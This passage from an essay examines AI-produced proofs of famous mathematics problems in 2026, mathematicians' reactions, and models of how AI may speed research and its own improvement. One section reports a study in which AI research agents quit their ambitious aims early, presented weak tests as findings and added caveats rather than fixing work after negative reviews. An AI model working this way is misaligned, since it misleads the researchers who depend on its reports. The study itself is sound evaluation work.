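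The first formal Yang–Mills theorem was not quite the one OpenAI had announced, and only people who knew the physics could tell. This is a second way a Lean proof can mislead, different from the Navier–Stokes case, where the theorem was right but the paper was a poor guide to the proof.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) denies that OpenAI has solved half of the Clay problem. He also rejects its claim to have constructed a version of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. The disagreement over Yang–Mills is mostly about what counts as proving that the theory exists, which Lean can't settle.

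The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that the result is a very important milestone but probably won't change how physicists work. The result builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If so, a shortage of researchers held this problem back, as Noah Smith would expect, and machines made up for it. But Witten knows of no similar groundwork for the mass gap, and he guesses a proof is "pretty far off".

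### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

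1. *The statement is correct.* Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

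The third check guards against the kind of problem the Yang–Mills committee found. None of the four checks required anyone to understand the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

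Reading the proof's original 17 million lines at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in an extremely compressed version, and that some leading mathematicians were starting to understand it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has also released a draft explanation of its methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is early evidence that people can follow at least some of what machines discover, though later and with a lot of work.

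The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a computer check alone is not enough for the prize.

In the newsletter *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, therandomarchivist lists claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made between 23 and 25 November, including Anthropic's claim to have proved a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of computing certain formulas. The proof came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, but people still had to check it, according to the newsletter.

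### What mathematicians want from a solution

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration (reproduced in Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They grant that AI could help people understand mathematics, but say that its makers' goals conflict with those of mathematicians.

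They argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore a good sign that human understanding had grown. If a machine can produce solutions without people going through this process, that sign is no longer reliable, and a company that collects solutions to show off its models may add very little to human understanding.

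Tao thinks this happened with the Riemann Hypothesis. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared the proof to strip-mining. His description may have been fair in the first days, but it will become less so if Rubinstein and others succeed in explaining the proof.

Tao also worries that good open problems are running out. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that companies are mining them in a "non-renewable fashion", and that a mere rumour about someone's work can set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. OpenAI has said that its effort began with a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster, which supports Tao's point about rumours.

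Tao's remedy is for mathematicians to stop treating hard problems as their main goal. In a talk at Harvard, he proposed leaving the heavy technical work to AI while people ask new questions, explain results and direct the machines, according to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) casts doubt on whether this division of labour can last, warning that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems, write explanations or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". If so, Tao's plan suits present systems better than it would suit a superintelligence.

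Others want mathematicians to refuse to cooperate. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power", denies that it advances the subject and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also says OpenAI ignored its own advisory group, whose first statement began by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models. Windows on Theory describes a proposal by a mathematician named Weinreich for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI.

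OpenAI says it published the Navier–Stokes proof to show the world how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from future models. It also says that new mathematics could have a wide range of applications, and it set up the advisory group to help it review and communicate such results. Showing the world AI's progress is a good reason to publish a striking result, because mathematicians need time to prepare, but it is a weaker reason to release more than 700 manuscripts together, most of them without a formal proof. The Association's claim that the release does not advance mathematics at all is hard to reconcile with Calegari's praise for some of the ideas.

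Much of the criticism is about how companies publish, which they could change without weakening their models. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October that the labs were doing only one part of the job. A company could fairly easily cite earlier work, publish its proofs promptly and check that a paper matches its Lean code. Under Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegating research, the harder part would be making sure that people could still defend and dispute the results without the AI.

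### Why solving the central problems doesn't finish a field

Calegari is more hopeful. He points out that the October manuscripts made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures connecting number theory to other parts of mathematics. Even if OpenAI had solved all of those problems, he writes, it would be naive to call number theory finished, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. Once chemists had the table, they could ask much better questions about how elements combine.

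Calegari also gives an example from mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Mathematicians announced a complete list of them in the 1980s, after decades of work, and filled the last gap about twenty years later. According to news.at, Calegari says that interest in the area then fell, although rich questions remained.

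Questions remained because a list of building blocks doesn't show everything that one can build from them. For example, more than 49 billion different groups have exactly 1,024 elements, and all of them are built from ten copies of the same two-element group, put together in different ways.

The classification was therefore complete, but there was still plenty to find out about finite groups. Many people moved on to other things anyway, which is a mild case of abandonment. A field may lose people simply because its most famous problem has been solved, even when machines have not displaced them and nobody has shown that the remaining questions are unimportant.

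The same could happen to other fields as AI solves their central problems. Machines could in principle take up any questions people abandon, but somebody has to pay for the computing. If companies choose problems mainly to show what their models can do, as the Fields medallists complain, they will have little reason to work on obscure ones.

Even before AI arrived, mathematicians had results that no single person fully understood. The proof of the classification runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the whole proof with AI, finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The formalisation gave mathematicians better reason to trust a proof that people had written, but it did not explain the proof to them.

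### Students, jobs and what people work on

Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on what they can control in hiring, publishing and training students. According to news.at's summary of his proposals, journals should judge every paper as if its author had used AI, and ask why the result is interesting. Departments should care less about publication lists and more about candidates' breadth, technical skill and sense of where mathematics should go. Students should get more practice in explaining mathematics. He says experienced mathematicians who fear that AI will overtake them are not ambitious enough.

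That may be little comfort to someone whose problems AI has just solved. After the October release, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin told French radio that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research and that he had cried about it, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*. His reaction shows that even the most successful mathematicians can feel excluded, but not how many do. Avigad's *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) found the responses on mathematics blogs generally positive, but it appeared the day before the October release, so the mood may have changed since.

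Revue21 also describes a short story that the mathematician Richard Schwartz published in September. It is set in 2035, when his department at Brown University has shrunk to an "AI group" that deciphers obscure texts written by machines, much as human scientists do in Ted Chiang's story. The hero learns that AI has proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The real proof came nine years earlier, and mathematics departments still exist.

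AI has also opened mathematical research to some newcomers. therandomarchivist reports that a sixteen-year-old working with GPT-6.2 Astra had built a public catalogue of 168 entries on open conjectures by 26 November, 87 of them with formally verified results. If that is accurate, a schoolgirl can now contribute to research that once required years of training. The count alone doesn't show how much she understands of what she publishes.

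Maggi (2026) argues in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* that the number of new results can't show which age has begun, because output would rise spectacularly in both. In his golden age, AI helps train a new generation of independent scientists, while in the dark age independent human research declines. It would take years to tell which is happening, because students who learn to rely on AI now will not be running departments until the 2040s.

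### How far mathematics resembles other sciences

Mathematics is probably the easiest science for an AI to take over, because it needs no laboratory. Ten thousand agents can work on a proof without waiting for a crystal to grow or a patient to recover. As Defector points out, physicists ultimately need experiments to choose between theories, and biologists depend on experiments even more.

Mathematics also has Lean, which checks proofs automatically. With it, a model can try thousands of arguments and learn quickly which ones work, and outsiders can confirm a proof without trusting the company that produced it. In a reply to readers, Woit says that a Lean proof of something new and important guarantees that the paper contains something worthwhile, however badly written it is. He sees no such guarantee for AI-written theories in physics, where language models can easily produce work that only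 looks valuable.

Even a superintelligence with its own laboratories would have to wait for experimental results. If machines do exclude people from science, this is therefore likely to happen sooner in some fields than in others, with mathematics among the first.

Events in the less than three months between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the end of November showed that AI can solve problems that had defeated people for generations, and that people can begin to understand a solution within days. That period is much too short to tell whether mathematicians will keep up or lose interest, since closing the gap in the classification of finite simple groups alone took about twenty years.

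## Measurements and models of how AI changes the pace of research

Research was becoming less productive for decades before AI began to prove theorems. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in every industry they examined. AI might reverse the trend by supplying as many researchers as anyone can afford to run, or whatever caused the trend might slow AI researchers too.

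### More researchers, less progress from each

Bloom and colleagues use a simple equation:

growth = research effort × research productivity

Growth is how fast something, such as chip density, improves. Effort is roughly the number of researchers, and productivity is how much growth each one produces. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, so growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold. Productivity must therefore have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was.

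Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. Suppose AI gave the industry ten times as many researchers overnight and then no more. The next doubling would take about ten weeks instead of two years, but each one after that would take 15% longer than the one before. After 17 doublings and nearly 13 years, the industry would be back to one doubling every two years. It would have made 34 years of progress in 13, but it would have to keep adding researchers to sustain the faster pace.

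People disagree about why productivity fell. John Horgan would say that the great discoveries are running out. The economists Ekerdt and Wu, whom Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, blame part of the fall on the growth of the profession, which they estimate lowered the average ability of American researchers by between 37% and 53%. But even a 53% drop accounts for only about a factor of two, so most of an 18-fold decline would still need another explanation. AI systems doing research would avoid this drop in ability, because a company can copy its best one.

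In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor collect evidence that science as a whole has slowed relative to the resources that go into it. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Yet when researchers compared Nobel-winning discoveries, they rated those from the 1980s about as important as those from the 1910s. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every such measure is flawed. For example, one popular method of identifying "disruptive" papers excludes AlphaFold.

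### What happens when scientists use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a small language model to classify papers by whether they used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its classifications mostly agreed with those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

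Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. But teams that used AI had fewer junior members, 1.99 on average compared with 2.89, so AI may be helping some junior scientists while reducing the number of places for others.

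Ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to try AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how spread out each batch was. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same subject without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI needs data, so researchers who use it work on subjects where data is plentiful.

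The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the AI papers used methods older than language models, although the early data since 2023 look similar.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited. This finding and the seemingly opposite one before it could both be true, since each paper might do something new with a popular dataset while hardly anyone studies questions that have no such data.

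### How AI could slow science down

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett warn that AI may lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three mistakes that scientists could make. Scientists may think they understand something because their software predicts it well, or believe they are exploring every possibility when they are limited to those the software can test. They may also assume that the software is neutral, although its output reflects the viewpoints in its data and those of its makers. Messeri and Crockett based their warning on what scientists hope to do with AI, and did not measure how often anyone makes these mistakes. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found fits the second mistake, but their data can't show whether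 the scientists believed they were exploring every possibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could even slow progress. They suspect that science has slowed partly because researchers publish too much. Researchers can read only a small fraction of the papers in a large field, so they concentrate on those that are already famous and overlook unusual ideas. If this is right, using AI to write more papers could make the problem worse.

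They also worry about mistakes. They found that, even before language models, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding small extra circles to their orbits, and better predictions alone would not have led them to put the Sun there instead.

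Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could drive researchers out of a field, as happened with the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young man, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations. Other mathematicians then advised students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out", and most researchers left. Thurston thought that plenty of good questions remained. He blamed the departures partly on his own write-ups, which newcomers found hard to follow, and partly on a system that gives mathematicians credit for proving theorems rather than for helping others understand them.

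A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it is about the AI of July 2025, while the optimists mean much more capable systems. This objection is strong against the point about errors, since a better system should make fewer of them and could find other people's. It is weaker against the point about attention, because a more capable AI could publish even more and people would have no more time to read it.

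### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. Researchers spend 80 of them reading, planning, analysing and writing, and 20 waiting for cells to grow. If AI did the 80 weeks of work instantly, the project would still take 20 weeks, so research would go five times faster. Even a much more intelligent AI could shorten the project further only by reducing that wait.

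In general, if a share *p* of the time disappears and the rest stays the same, research speeds up by 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the time that disappears | How many times faster research becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

If AI does those 80 weeks of work only ten times faster, the work still takes 8 weeks. The whole project then takes 28 weeks, so research goes about 3.6 times faster.

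Researchers can partly get around this limit by running many projects at once, which produces more results each year even though each project still takes 20 weeks. This requires more laboratories, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. An AI might also shorten the wait itself by choosing experiments so well that researchers need only half as many. The wait would then fall to 10 weeks, and the project would go ten times faster.

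A bottleneck of this kind may be why Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug research after AlphaFold.

### Forecasts of a century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. As the table above shows, a tenfold speedup requires cutting the time taken by 90%. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world instantly and the idea that it would add very little.

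In a passage that Lockwood quotes with approval, Amodei says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both are at least 100 times the usual pace, so he can't be objecting to the speed alone. Presumably he thinks a year is too short to get laboratories, factories and clinical trials going, however clever the AI is.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue more broadly that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their main reason is that the amount of research AI can do is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, effort would grow fast enough to outweigh the fall in productivity. This avoids the weakness of the one-off increase in the chip example, but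 only while AI's research capacity keeps growing and AI can do the research that is holding progress back.

Noah Smith's case for a golden age of science, published in October 2026, is that AI removes several limits at once. Human scientists take decades to train and may be past their most original years by the time they reach the frontier of their field. AI can take in the whole literature quickly and connect more fields than any one person knows. Smith also expects it to nearly eliminate the time needed to develop a theory. Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the measurements that led to quantum theory, and Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data.

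These examples support his argument less than he thinks, because he says theory is typically the short part of the cycle, and the table shows that removing a short part makes little difference. He also describes how OpenAI used thousands of agents to analyse data on how disrupting genes affects mouse brain cells. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the analysis would have taken people months to a year. It produced leads that researchers still have to test in a laboratory.

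These writers disagree mainly about how much of research would still take as long as it does now. Smith and Forethought think research lacks thinkers, which AI can supply. Amodei expects experiments and institutions to slow research somewhat, but not enough to prevent a tenfold increase in its pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think science lacks attention and understanding, which more papers would use up. Smith concedes that people may still have to do some essential task, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, but he would bet against this lasting.

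### AI doing research on AI

AI research is a good place to look for a large increase in speed, because most of its experiments run on computers. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding tool. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the amount of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them roughly four times as productive, while technical workers in a separate survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times.

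None of these figures measures research progress directly. Code can get longer without getting better, and people are poor judges of how fast they would have worked without help. Cunningham and colleagues think that the size of the gains is hard to interpret but that the upward trend is clear.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that AI went from doing tasks that would take a person about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that would take about 12 hours in 2026. He argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours. But somebody has to decide which tasks to do and notice when they are unproductive.

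*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do this part too. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so they could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

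The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own. They tested these on small or artificial datasets, decided that the ideas were wrong and presented this as a finding. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI systems to review drafts, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

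Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The models were also older than the one that produced OpenAI's mathematical results a few weeks later. Still, the test points to an important difference between proving theorems and doing open-ended research. An agent can use Lean to check a proof, but in open-ended research it has to judge for itself whether its evidence is good enough, and these agents judged badly.

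### Whether the feedback sustains itself

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that this depends on how strong the feedback is. They ask when progress in AI would keep speeding up even if nobody added any more human researchers or computers, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

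1. *The return to research*, or how much more efficient AI training becomes when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate this at 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. *The effect of better AI on research*, or how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
3. *The effect of efficiency on AI*, or how many points the index rises as training becomes more efficient. The estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

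With these estimates, the second quantity has to be at least 15% for the feedback to keep progress going, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6. An improvement of 1% would then lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, so progress would be faster but the total would level off at roughly 2.4%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

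The result is very sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient every year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the product is already about 1.2. Another listed estimate, 1.5 times a year for small models, gives about 0.2. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

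Even a real acceleration might stop early. If engineers have already reached 50% of the best possible efficiency in one part of training, they can at most double it. An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might get much better at tasks such as programming and mathematics, which have easily checked results and are useful for improving AI, without improving nearly as much at medicine or field biology.

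*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In its model, AI could cross the threshold before anyone noticed progress speeding up, and progress could also be very fast without crossing it. The speed at which new AI models improve therefore can't show on its own whether the feedback has become self-sustaining.

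Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model the rest of the economy, in which better technology funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite. Real growth cannot become infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to take effect first. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent this result if automation spreads fast enough. As the table of speed-ups shows, the limit rises from 5 to 100 as the automated share of the work goes from 80% to 99%. That automation will spread so fast is an assumption, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents are a reason to doubt that it will soon do so in open-ended research.

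### Applying these estimates to a superintelligence

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. A 2022 repeat of the survey gave the same medians. The typical respondent therefore expected a dramatic acceleration, but probably only after a delay, which is consistent with laboratories and institutions taking time to adapt. But AI experts do not necessarily know much about what slows research in chemistry or medicine.

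Models have a different weakness, which is that their data come from research done by people, lately with some help from AI. Bloom and colleagues measured what happens when an industry adds more people of roughly the usual ability, which reveals little about adding minds far more capable than any person's. Ten times as many physicists in 1905 might not have discovered relativity ten times sooner, because the difficulty was in having the right idea. A mind that has such ideas easily might make progress much faster than the trend suggests. Progress could also be slower than the trend suggests. If the remaining questions in physics require enormous accelerators, a superintelligence might soon have more good theories than anyone could test.

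Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood. They assume in their calculation that research by AI adds to earlier results in the same way as human research, which lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI will do. They also rely on a steady relation between computing power and test scores, which nobody has observed beyond the range of existing models.

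The usual measures of progress may stop working too. Paper and citation counts were imperfect even when people wrote all the papers, and they mean much less when a company can release more than 700 manuscripts in a day. Direct measures, such as how long people live or how much energy a battery holds, would still work. But life expectancy would rise just as much whether or not people understood the new medicine, so even an accurate measure of the pace of progress couldn't distinguish AI that speeds up human research from AI that excludes people from it.
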